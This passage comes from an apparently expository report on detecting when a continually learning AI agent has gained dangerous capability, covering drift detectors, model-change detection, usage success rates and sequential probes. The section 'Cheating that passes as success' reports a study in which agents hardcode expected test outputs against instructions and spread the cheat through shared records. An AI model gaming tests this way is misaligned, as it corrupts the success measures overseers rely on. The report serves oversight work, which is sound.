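The 200 routine procedures added 2 successes, well within chance, while the single entry added 34. The company starts a full assessment that week and removes the entry from the live library until the result is in. If the screen flags 40 entries a year, each probe costs $500, and two probes lead to full assessments, the annual total is $420,000.

If the agent had learned to keep the same kind of record while reconciling a customer's accounts, the text would be about invoices, the classifier would label it harmless, and the company would not run the security probe. The company could reduce this risk by also probing a random sample of unflagged entries, or by running the probe on the whole system every week, whatever the agent had saved.

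## Drift detectors built to catch failures

Companies' machine-learning operations teams already use drift detectors, which are statistical tests that raise an alarm when new data no longer resemble the old. Operators might want to reuse these tools as retesting triggers because they are cheap, well tested, and able to track the results of a whole system, whatever it has saved or learned. But most are designed to detect a model that is getting worse, and they can easily miss one that is getting better at something dangerous.

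### What operations teams monitor

Ordinary software often produces an error message when it receives the wrong kind of input. Machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, point out. A fraud detector faced with a new scam goes on giving answers, and more of them are wrong. Operations teams therefore monitor three things:

| Quantity | Example for a coding and IT agent | What the team needs |
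|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Topics and lengths of customers' requests | The requests |
| Outputs | Tools used, length of answers, share of requests refused | The answers |
| Error rate | Share of tasks that the agent fails | A verdict on each task |

The classic concern is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. For example, a kind of payment that was innocent last year may now be a sign of fraud. The error rate is the most direct evidence of failure, but measuring it requires the correct outputs, which may come late or never. Teams without them monitor the model's inputs and its own outputs instead.

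### DDM and the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the drift detection method, or DDM, for models that learn from a stream of examples. It works in four steps:

1. After task number i, DDM calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. It stores the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
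3. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts saving examples.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, DDM declares drift, and the system trains a new model on the examples saved since the warning.

Suppose the invented company's agent has failed 30% of its first 1,000 tasks, its lowest failure rate so far. The standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, so the alarm level is about 34.3%. If the agent then starts failing 38% of its tasks, DDM raises the alarm after about 670 more tasks.

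Gama and colleagues tested DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market that expanded into neighbouring areas during the period. A model trained on all the earlier data got 18.7% of its price predictions wrong on the last day. When they used DDM to set how much recent data to train on, the error was 10.4%, the same as with the best training period they found in hindsight. On census data from a single point in time, where they expected no drift, DDM raised no alarms.

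### ADWIN and the sliding window

DDM averages over all results since its last restart, so a long history can slow its response. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length to the rate of change.

As results arrive, ADWIN tries different places to split the window into an older and a newer part. It compares the average of the two parts at each split. If they differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN reports a change and drops the oldest results. In its basic form, the threshold is

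ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

where n is the number of results in the window, δ is the accepted false alarm rate, and m comes from the sizes of the two parts, n₀ and n₁, through 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. With 1,000 tasks in each part and δ at 5%, the averages have to differ by about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 in each part, 3.8 points are enough.

### Two-sample tests on inputs

A team that has no verdicts can test whether the inputs have changed. Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of doing this on pictures. The most successful approach had these steps:

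1. Collect a sample of inputs from a time when the model worked well and a sample of recent ones.
2. Reduce each input to a few numbers. The best choice was the set of probabilities that an existing classifier gave to each possible label, such as the ten digits.
3. For each of these K numbers, find the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions: Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|, where F(z) is the share of the sample at or below z. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
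4. Raise the alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. With α at 5% and ten numbers, the limit is 0.5%.

For an agent, the operator could run the requests through an embedding model and then apply the same test.

Such tests also detect harmless changes. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects taken from one range of angles as the old sample and photographs from the opposite range as the new one. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. The test even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

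### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a useful monitor should ignore harmless changes. Their method starts from the model's error rate on a labelled sample from before release and calculates an upper confidence limit, U. As verdicts on new cases arrive, it keeps updating a lower confidence limit, L, on the current error rate. The alarm sounds when

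L > U + tolerance

In one simulation, the old sample had 1,000 cases, which put U, the upper limit on the old error, about 2.5 points above the measured error. The tolerance was 5 points, so the lower limit on the new error had to exceed the old measured error by about 7.5 points.

The confidence limits stay valid however often the team checks them, which ordinary tests do not guarantee. If a team ran a separate test each week with a 5% false alarm rate, it would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in half a year (1 − 0.95²⁶). Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps that chance below a chosen limit for as long as the monitor runs.

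The method does what operations teams want. In tests on distorted pictures of digits, it consistently raised the alarm only for the kind of distortion that really hurt the classifier. But it treats any fall in the error rate as harmless, and an agent that gains a dangerous ability may well make fewer errors.

### Improvement becomes the new normal

DDM also raises an alarm only when the error rate rises. Suppose the invented company's agent fails 30% of its first 1,000 tasks and 22% of the next 1,000. The running error rate falls to 26%, and DDM stores this as its new minimum. It raises no alarm, although the agent now completes many tasks that it used to fail.

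The Drift Detection Method (DDM) was designed for systems that keep learning, and it assumes that they improve. Gama and colleagues based it on a theoretical result that a model learning from stable data makes fewer errors as it sees more examples.

The new minimum can also cause a false alarm. If the company found and deleted the skill behind the improvement, the error rate might return to 30%. DDM would declare drift about 2,700 tasks later, even though the agent was performing as it did when testers last assessed it.

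Newer tools also mostly look for increases in error. According to its manual, the version of DDM in Frouros, a software library of drift detectors, signals drift when the error is significantly higher than in the initial data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when losses exceed their normal level.

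Researchers who monitor agents often define drift as failure. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for adversarial or misleading memories that change what an agent does, so its definition excludes a sound procedure that gives the agent a new ability. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift as progressive degradation and combines 12 measures into a stability index, which Rath tested only in simulations. Several of these measures compare current behaviour with the agent's first 20 interactions. An agent that found a better way to use its tools could therefore score as less stable, and the operator would mistake the improvement for degradation.

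The solution is a two-sided test, which detects falls in the error rate as well as rises. ADWIN is already two-sided, because it tests the size of a difference regardless of its sign. An operator could also add the reverse of Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which would raise an alarm when the upper limit on the current error rate falls below the lower limit on the old one minus the tolerance.

However, a two-sided test on the overall error rate fires when the agent improves at anything, and the company is trying to improve it. It would also fire if customers began to send easier tasks. If the company counts refusals as failures, the error rate would fall as the agent refused less, even if it became no more capable.

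### Rare hazards disappear in the average

Most of what a deployed agent does is harmless, so an overall rate says little about hazardous tasks. Suppose 1% of the invented company's tasks are long attacks on networks, which customers order to test their own defences. The procedure that the agent saves in week 30 raises its success on these tasks from 10% to 60%. In 1,000 tasks there are only ten such attacks, and the agent now succeeds at six of them instead of one. The overall success rate rises by

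0.01 × (60% − 10%) = 0.5 points

from 70% to 70.5%. But the standard error of a 70% success rate on 1,000 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 points, so the rise is about a third of the normal random variation. To make the change twice the standard error of a before-and-after comparison, the company would need about 67,000 tasks on each side. At 1,000 tasks a week, that would take more than a year after the crossing.

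Tests on inputs have the same weakness. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the pictures, their best method detected the shift in 54% of trials with 1,000 pictures and 66% with 10,000. When they altered every picture, it detected the shift in 84% of trials with 1,000 pictures. They suggest looking for unusual individual items when a change affects only a small part of the data.

An operator can avoid the dilution by tracking each field separately. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) includes subgroup error rates among the quantities worth monitoring. If long records show that the agent used to succeed at 10% of network attacks, the chance of six or more successes in ten at that rate is about 1 in 7,000. Ten tasks in the right field would then provide better evidence than 1,000 mixed tasks.

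Testing more fields raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests 20 fields every week, each at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in any week is 64%. The operator can bring the overall rate back to 5% by dividing it among the fields, at 0.25% each, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

A greater difficulty is that customers may never ask for the hazardous task, or the agent may always refuse it. In either case, the agent's recorded success rate in that field doesn't measure what it could do. Sorting tasks by field can also miss skills that transfer between fields.

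### The baseline moves with the system

Some monitors compare each period with the one before it. The team never has to update an old reference, but these monitors can miss a slow improvement.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a week and its success rate starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point every week. The difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, more than twice the weekly rise. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one will probably not raise an alert while the success rate rises 26 points in half a year, to 76%.

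If the company compares every week with the fixed starting point, the difference exceeds three standard errors in week 7.

ADWIN falls between these two designs. Its window would grow until the trend became detectable. At the threshold given above, it would report a change in about week 11, then drop its oldest results and continue. By week 26, the window would no longer hold any results from the time of the last full assessment, so an operator who looked only at the current window would underestimate how much the agent had changed since then.

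A fixed reference has a drawback too. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learn from their surroundings. Monitors with fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while those with adaptive baselines missed an agent that turned against the group slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

Choosing a baseline is easier for retesting than for general security. Legitimate learning can take a system over a capability threshold just as an attack can, so the operator wants to know about both. As with token budgets, the baseline should be the reference state. The operator still has to work out what caused a gain, since a 26-point rise might come from better invoice processing, better hacking or simpler requests.

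### Input monitors watch the users

A test on inputs compares one set of requests with another, without using the agent's weights, skills or tools. It therefore has no change to detect if the agent learns to break into networks while its customers keep sending the same mix of requests. The test may also fire on the day a security firm signs up and sends hundreds of questions about vulnerabilities, before the agent has learned anything from them.

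That second alarm can still give an early hint. CodeBot's conversations with security researchers, for example, came before its gain in ability. A shift in the inputs shows what a system has the chance to practise, but not whether it has learned.

Monitoring outputs can reveal changes in the system itself, but a stable output rate can hide them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. It proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning as well. A large and lasting shift in that reasoning would call for a review, but stable written reasoning would not prove that the agent had stayed the same.

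Outputs also change when the inputs do. Xie notes that drift in a deployed language model may occur in the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or user feedback. To separate changes in the system from changes in users' requests, the operator can send the same requests to the reference state and the live system. Any difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the system.

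To replay requests, the operator has to keep a working copy of the old weights, memory store and tools. Tasks that change a customer's network need a safe copy of that network to run in. Someone also has to judge whether the old or the new system's result is better. A sample of ordinary requests will contain few hazardous tasks, so the operator has to choose some deliberately, which makes the replay a probe.

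### Detecting a single training step

Classic drift detectors miss many gains, but some newer tools detect almost any change in a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to let customers tell when a company has altered the model behind an online service. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single example.

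Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some services report the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Fine-tuning usually shifts nearly all the weights a little, so it also shifts the probabilities, even for a prompt that has nothing to do with the training. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because of differences in hardware and in what else the server is processing, so the method needs a statistical test:

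1. Send the service a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Do this ten times, and ten more times at a later date.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group of ten, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all the tokens is the test score, S.
3. Shuffle the 20 results into two random groups of ten, many times over, and calculate S for each shuffle. If few shuffles give a score as high as the real one, the model has probably changed.

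To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small alterations to models. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all, by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights. The original models had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights.

The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

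| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method cost about a thousandth as much as the cheaper of the other two. Its main weakness was in detecting updates made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights only about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary fine-tuning step, and all three methods struggled to detect such updates.

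In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a way to detect changes in a model using only its output. They developed it because only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported log probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

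Five such prompts, sampled three times each, gave an AUC of about 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only outputs reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. Using log probabilities is still cheaper where a service provides them.

### Why a detected change says little about a gain

The test score S uses absolute differences, so it has no direction. Even the method based on algebra questions discards the direction, because it averages the absolute change in accuracy on each question. A model that used to fail ten of the questions every time and now always solves them would get the same score as a model that used to solve them every time and now always fails.

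The size of a detector's score is also a poor guide to whether a model has become more capable. TinyChange includes model variants with every weight in selected parts removed. This damage is easy to detect but does not make the model more capable. Training on a single problem, by contrast, doubled a small model's maths score.

For a system that learns all the time, an alarm for any change carries almost no information. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an update brought a dangerous gain, once the alarm has sounded:

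P(gain | alarm) = P(alarm | gain) × P(gain) / P(alarm)

Suppose one of the invented company's 52 weekly updates takes the agent over a capability threshold. Before any alarm, each update has a 1/52, or 1.9%, chance of being that one. A perfect change detector fires after all 52 updates, so P(alarm) and P(alarm | gain) are both 1, and the chance after an alarm is still 1.9%. If the company ran a full assessment after every alarm, it would again pay $10.4 million a year. Making the detector less sensitive would help only if it then failed to fire more often for harmless updates than for dangerous ones, and nothing in its design makes that likely.

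Outsiders learn little from an alarm on a real service. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. In one case the reported tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The researchers could not distinguish changes to a model from changes to the hardware or software that runs it.

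Other methods filter out some of these harmless differences. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It compares their most likely answers, which deployment changes seldom affect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether the meaning of a model's answers has shifted. They collect several answers before and after a change, measure how similar the answers are among the old ones and between the old and new ones, and check whether the two sets of similarities differ by more than chance. Rewording the same advice should have little effect on the result. But a shift in meaning can be for better or worse, and someone has to mark the answers to find out which.

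Change detectors can also miss gains. If an agent saves a new skill but its weights stay fixed, the bare model responds to the letter "x" with the same probabilities as before. Sending the letter through the whole agent, including its memory store, could instead cause false alarms, because any saved note that reached the prompt might shift those probabilities.

These tools are more useful to a company that builds its agent on another company's model, because its own change register won't record the supplier's changes. In their 23-day trial of the output-only method, Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight model to an entirely different one with 14 billion. A customer that had tested its agent on the smaller model would have had good reason to run a probe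 that day.

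## Task success in everyday use

Unlike a change detector, a success rate can indicate whether a system has improved or got worse. If a coding agent completes a larger share of its customers' tasks this month than last, it may have become more capable, and the operator can see the increase in records it already keeps. But the rate also depends on who uses the agent, what they ask for and how they check the results, so it can change while the agent stays the same.

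### What operators can measure

| Measure | How operators obtain it | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | A model reads each transcript and judges the outcome | Easier tasks, clearer instructions |
| Accepted suggestions | Share of the agent's edits that users keep | Users who check less |
| Length of unattended work | Time from the user's message until the agent stops | Slower or faster hardware, longer tasks |
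| Human interventions | Interruptions per session or per message | New habits of supervision |
| Retries | Errors, failed tests and repeated attempts in the transcript | Harder tasks |
| Difficulty of tasks attempted | A model estimates how long a skilled person would need | More ambitious users |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures task success in two ways for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For judged success, a model reads the whole transcript and assesses whether the user achieved their goal. Verified success also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project that matches the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

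Users with at least an intermediate grasp of the task reached partial success or better in 91–92% of sessions, but reached verified success, a stricter measure, in only 28–33%. Verified success requires hard evidence, and a session can go well without leaving any, so the verified rate can rise merely because users run tests more often.

How often users accept suggestions is a weak measure for a company like Cursor, which trains its models on users' reactions. This training directly increases acceptance, whether or not the model gains any ability that matters for a full assessment.

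### Classifying conversations in private

Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and many customers would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to classify conversations without showing them to staff:

1. A model describes each conversation, for example by the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar descriptions together.
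3. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes any that contain private information.
5. Staff see the groups and their sizes, but not the conversations.

The tool put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the invented company with the coding and IT agent could classify a year's 52,000 tasks for about $25. Agents' transcripts are longer than chats, but even at 20 times the price, classification would cost about $500, far less than a $200,000 assessment.

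Judging whether a task succeeded is harder than identifying its topic. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use its models, Anthropic compared its success classifier's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. The classifier's ratings matched the researcher's more closely when it was given a simple question than when it was given a detailed one. The company trusts such measures to show the right direction but not exact values.

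The results also depend on how staff word the question, as Anthropic (2026) found when it let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Some questions worked well on a public set of chats but gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. The errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations. An operator who wants to compare months should keep both the question and the judging model fixed. If it has to replace the judging model, it can run the new one on a sample of old conversations to see how much of the change in results comes from the replacement.

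### Longer unattended work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documents a usage measure that rose quickly. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from the user's message until the agent stopped. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

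Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If better models alone had caused the rise, it should have jumped at each launch, so Anthropic also points to users' growing trust in the agent, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. A full assessment covers the product improvements because they are part of the system, but turn length does not distinguish their effect from that of users' growing trust.

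From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled in about a month and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. A trigger set at 40 minutes would have fired during the rise, and the later fall gives no sign that the agent had lost an ability.

Better systems can also produce shorter turns. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes. An agent that asks fewer questions will have longer turns without being more capable, because a turn ends when the agent asks a question.

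Interventions are also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest of four classes of task doubled. This is consistent with a real improvement in the system, particularly since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, but the staff had also had four more months of practice. Among users in general, interruptions rise with experience, from 5% of turns for newcomers to about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newer users, and step in when something goes wrong.

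Usage can lag behind ability, too. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while in actual use the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time, so they are not directly comparable, but Anthropic concludes that people let its models do less than the models can. If so, a rise in unattended work may only mean that users are starting to use an ability that testers measured months ago. A new ability could also not appear in usage records until somebody tries it.

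### Users who get better at using the system

Success rates also rise with experience. In the March Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between users with the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use.

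Practice may explain this, but early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Whatever the cause, an operator's success rate can rise by several percentage points as its customers change or learn. In the Claude Code study, novices at a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, at least 13 points below users rated intermediate or higher. If 30% of a company's sessions moved from novices to intermediate users, verified success would rise by about 4 points even if the agent stayed the same.

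OpenAI has data on the tasks people attempt. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold between January and June 2026. By May, according to OpenAI, the share was 25.6%. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their requests.

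The share of users who make at least one request above a given length rises when people use the product more, even if the requests get no longer. If each request has a 1% chance of being that long, a user who makes n requests has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of making at least one. That is about 10% for 10 requests and 63% for 100. An operator should instead track the share of requests above that length, or compare users who make similar numbers of requests.

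Johnston and colleagues also found large differences in Codex use between groups with access to the same models. Among people who had used either Codex or ChatGPT in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. They attribute such differences to context, including access to files, workers' skills and how an organisation reviews the results.

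### When the mix of tasks changes

An overall success rate can fall while the agent improves at everything. Suppose an agent starts with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| After | 85% | 35% | 70% | 50% |

Both rates rise by five points, but the total falls by five because customers bring more hard tasks. The total can also rise when the agent has not improved. If easy tasks grow to 70% of the work, for example, the total rises from 55% to 65%.

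The mix of requests often changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude's chat product rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Claude had succeeded at 78% of requests about managing everyday life and 61% of requests about software, so moving 7% of all conversations from software to everyday life would raise overall success by 1.2 points. Personal use also varies within a week, from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to the June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), so an operator should compare whole weeks.

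Improving a model can change the mix of tasks users bring to it. The January report warns that a better model might not raise the observed success rate, because users may bring it harder versions of similar tasks. In Claude Code, the estimated market value of an average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose, so the agent and its users together probably improved by more than the raw rates suggest.

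### Cheating that passes as success

An agent can also raise its measured success by cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

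When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, even though the weights never changed. If an operator counted passing tests as success, and 5% of its tasks had similarly faulty tests, this increase in cheating would raise its measured success rate by about 4.4 percentage points.

Cheating also spread without any mark of approval. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

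Vaid's results suggest that a second reviewer can correct the measured success rate more easily than it can stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. An operator can therefore have a reviewer check a sample of reported successes and lower the success rate to account for the false ones.

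One experiment is mildly reassuring about agents that learn through saved notes. Among agents whose conversation already included an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Cheating might spread further if the notes contained a reusable cheat. Every task in the study was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates in ordinary work could be quite different.

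### Why hazardous work leaves few records

Usage data are scarcest in the fields that a full assessment covers, partly because safeguards block many hazardous requests. The January report also excluded conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible violations, and groups of requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. The invented company's customers order about ten long attacks on networks each week, so this group would take 50 weeks to reach 500 conversations, and a small company might never reach 250 accounts.

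Even when hazardous actions do appear, they can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic scored nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on its models, many of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests, and the company could not tell which actions had real consequences. A rise in successful attacks could come from one customer buying a new set of practice exercises.

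An operator's safety team can work under different rules from those for published research. Anthropic passes groups of requests that break its usage rules to its safeguards team, and Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to look for unforeseen uses when the company launches new capabilities. A new group of requests with a high success rate is a useful sign even when the average success rate has not changed, because customers may have found something that testers never tried.

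### Fixed task groups and a frozen version

To correct for a changing mix, an operator can sort tasks into groups by subject and difficulty, and weight each group by its share of the work at the last full assessment. The adjusted success rate is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where p is the current success rate in each group and w is its old share. In the example with easy and hard tasks, S rises from 55% to 60%, which is the five-point gain that the raw total hid. The operator has to sort tasks by the request alone, because a task that went badly can look harder in hindsight.

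Task groups should be narrower than "debugging". The estimated value of a typical debugging task in Claude Code rose by about 32% in seven months, so that group would have contained different work at the end than at the start. The groups should also separate new users from experienced ones.

A stronger remedy is to keep the reference state in service as a frozen version and send it a random share of live tasks. Both versions then receive the same mix of users and tasks, so that mix can't explain a difference in their success rates. If the invented company sent 10% of its 1,000 weekly tasks to the frozen version, after 13 weeks it would have 1,300 results from that version and 11,700 from the live one. With success near 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so a gain of 4 points would stand out.

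The company should choose which version handles each request after the request arrives, so that customers cannot save their hardest tasks for the better one. It also has to keep the frozen version's facts about customers up to date. Otherwise the frozen version would fail because of outdated information, such as a customer's old server, and the live version would look more capable than it is. The main drawback is for the customers who get the frozen version.

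METR's study of Claude Code, which Anthropic hosted in its pilot, makes a simpler comparison, between older and newer models. According to Anthropic, the roughly 250,000 conversations came from a period that included a model release. METR's preliminary results suggest that the newer models save users significantly more time, and Claude's estimates of task length correlated with developers' known times. Usage data can thus show a difference between models when the date of the change is known, but gradual learning has no such date, so a frozen version is useful for comparison.

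### Debugging as a proxy for cyberattacks

Where hazardous tasks are rare, an operator can monitor harmless ones that need similar skills. Debugging is a natural proxy for cyberattack ability, since both tasks involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it breaks and testing the guess. Debugging is also common, as fixing broken things made up 26% of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's sample.

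In week 30, the invented company's agent saves a procedure for tracking what it has already tried, which should help with long debugging sessions as well as long attacks. Suppose customers order 80 of these debugging sessions a week and the success rate rises from 40% to 55%. After two weeks, the rise would be 3.7 standard errors relative to 1,600 sessions from before the last full assessment, but the success rate across all tasks would still be within its normal variation. The same signal would appear if the agent had learned the procedure while reconciling invoices, which a screen for security-related text would miss.

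But success at debugging would barely reflect a skill specific to attacks, such as avoiding a network's alarms. Proxies are even weaker for biology. According to the January report, Claude covers about half of microbiologists' tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment. Success at reading papers or planning experiments doesn't measure that hands-on work.

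### How well ordinary success tracks hazardous scores

Success rates in everyday use can differ widely from test scores, even for ordinary work. In the January report, Claude's success rate on requests from software customers fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In METR's controlled tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that point at 2 hours. In the chat product, the extrapolated figure was about 19 hours, perhaps because users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way. A capability threshold set in hours on a test therefore cannot be applied to usage data.

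Scores on general and hazardous tasks have risen at similar rates across model releases. AISI's time horizon for cyberattack tasks and METR's for mostly software tasks have both doubled roughly every four to five months. General progress is therefore a reasonable first guide to cyberattack ability when an operator replaces the whole model. But any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate, so these trends don't show whether an unusual rise in general ability comes with an unusual rise in cyberattack ability within a single system that learns from its own customers, which is what the operator needs to know.

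To find out whether the adjusted success rate and the hazardous test scores move together, the operator can record how much each changed between full assessments. With twice-yearly assessments, collecting ten such pairs would take five years, and they would still be weak evidence. If they showed a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. Until it has better evidence, an operator should run a security probe in the same week that a proxy field clearly rises, and should not postpone a test because the success rate is flat.

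## Repeated capability probes and change-point tests

A probe gives the operator results on hazardous tasks even if customers never request those tasks. At the price assumed earlier, $500 for 400 attempts, the invented company's weekly 50-item probe would cost $3,250 a year. But a score on 50 items varies a lot by chance, and an operator who checks it every week has many opportunities to mistake a lucky score for a gain in capability.

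### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

False alarms add up, as they do with weekly drift tests. Suppose the company chooses security items that the agent's reference state passes 20% of the time, so an unchanged agent passes about 10 out of 50 each week. If the company sets the alarm at 16 passes, an unchanged agent triggers it in only 3.1% of weeks, but has an 80% chance of triggering it at least once in a year.

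Raising the threshold to 20 passes would cut that chance to about 5%, but the company would be slow to notice a real gain. If the pass rate rose to 35%, it would wait almost four weeks on average for a week with 20 or more passes. Three weeks in a row with 17, 18 and 19 passes would not raise an alarm, although together they are very strong evidence of a change.

Testing after every result instead of once a week makes false alarms even more common. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) measured this while studying how to detect when an AI judge, a model that scores a product's answers, has changed its standards. Li repeated a z-test, a standard comparison of averages, at the 5% level after each new score, which Li calls the industry's default practice. On two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

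Sequential methods avoid the problem by setting one threshold for the whole period of monitoring and carrying evidence over from week to week.

### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known sequential method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. The operator chooses two pass rates: p₀, the rate of the reference state, and p₁, a higher rate that it wants to detect quickly. It then keeps a running score, S:

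1. Start with S = 0.
2. If the system passes an item, add ln(p₁/p₀). If it fails, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
3. If S falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when S reaches a threshold, h.

Each step is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is at a pass rate of p₁ than at p₀. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which compares the two pass rates over a whole run of results. S therefore tends to fall while the pass rate is p₀ and to rise once it is p₁.

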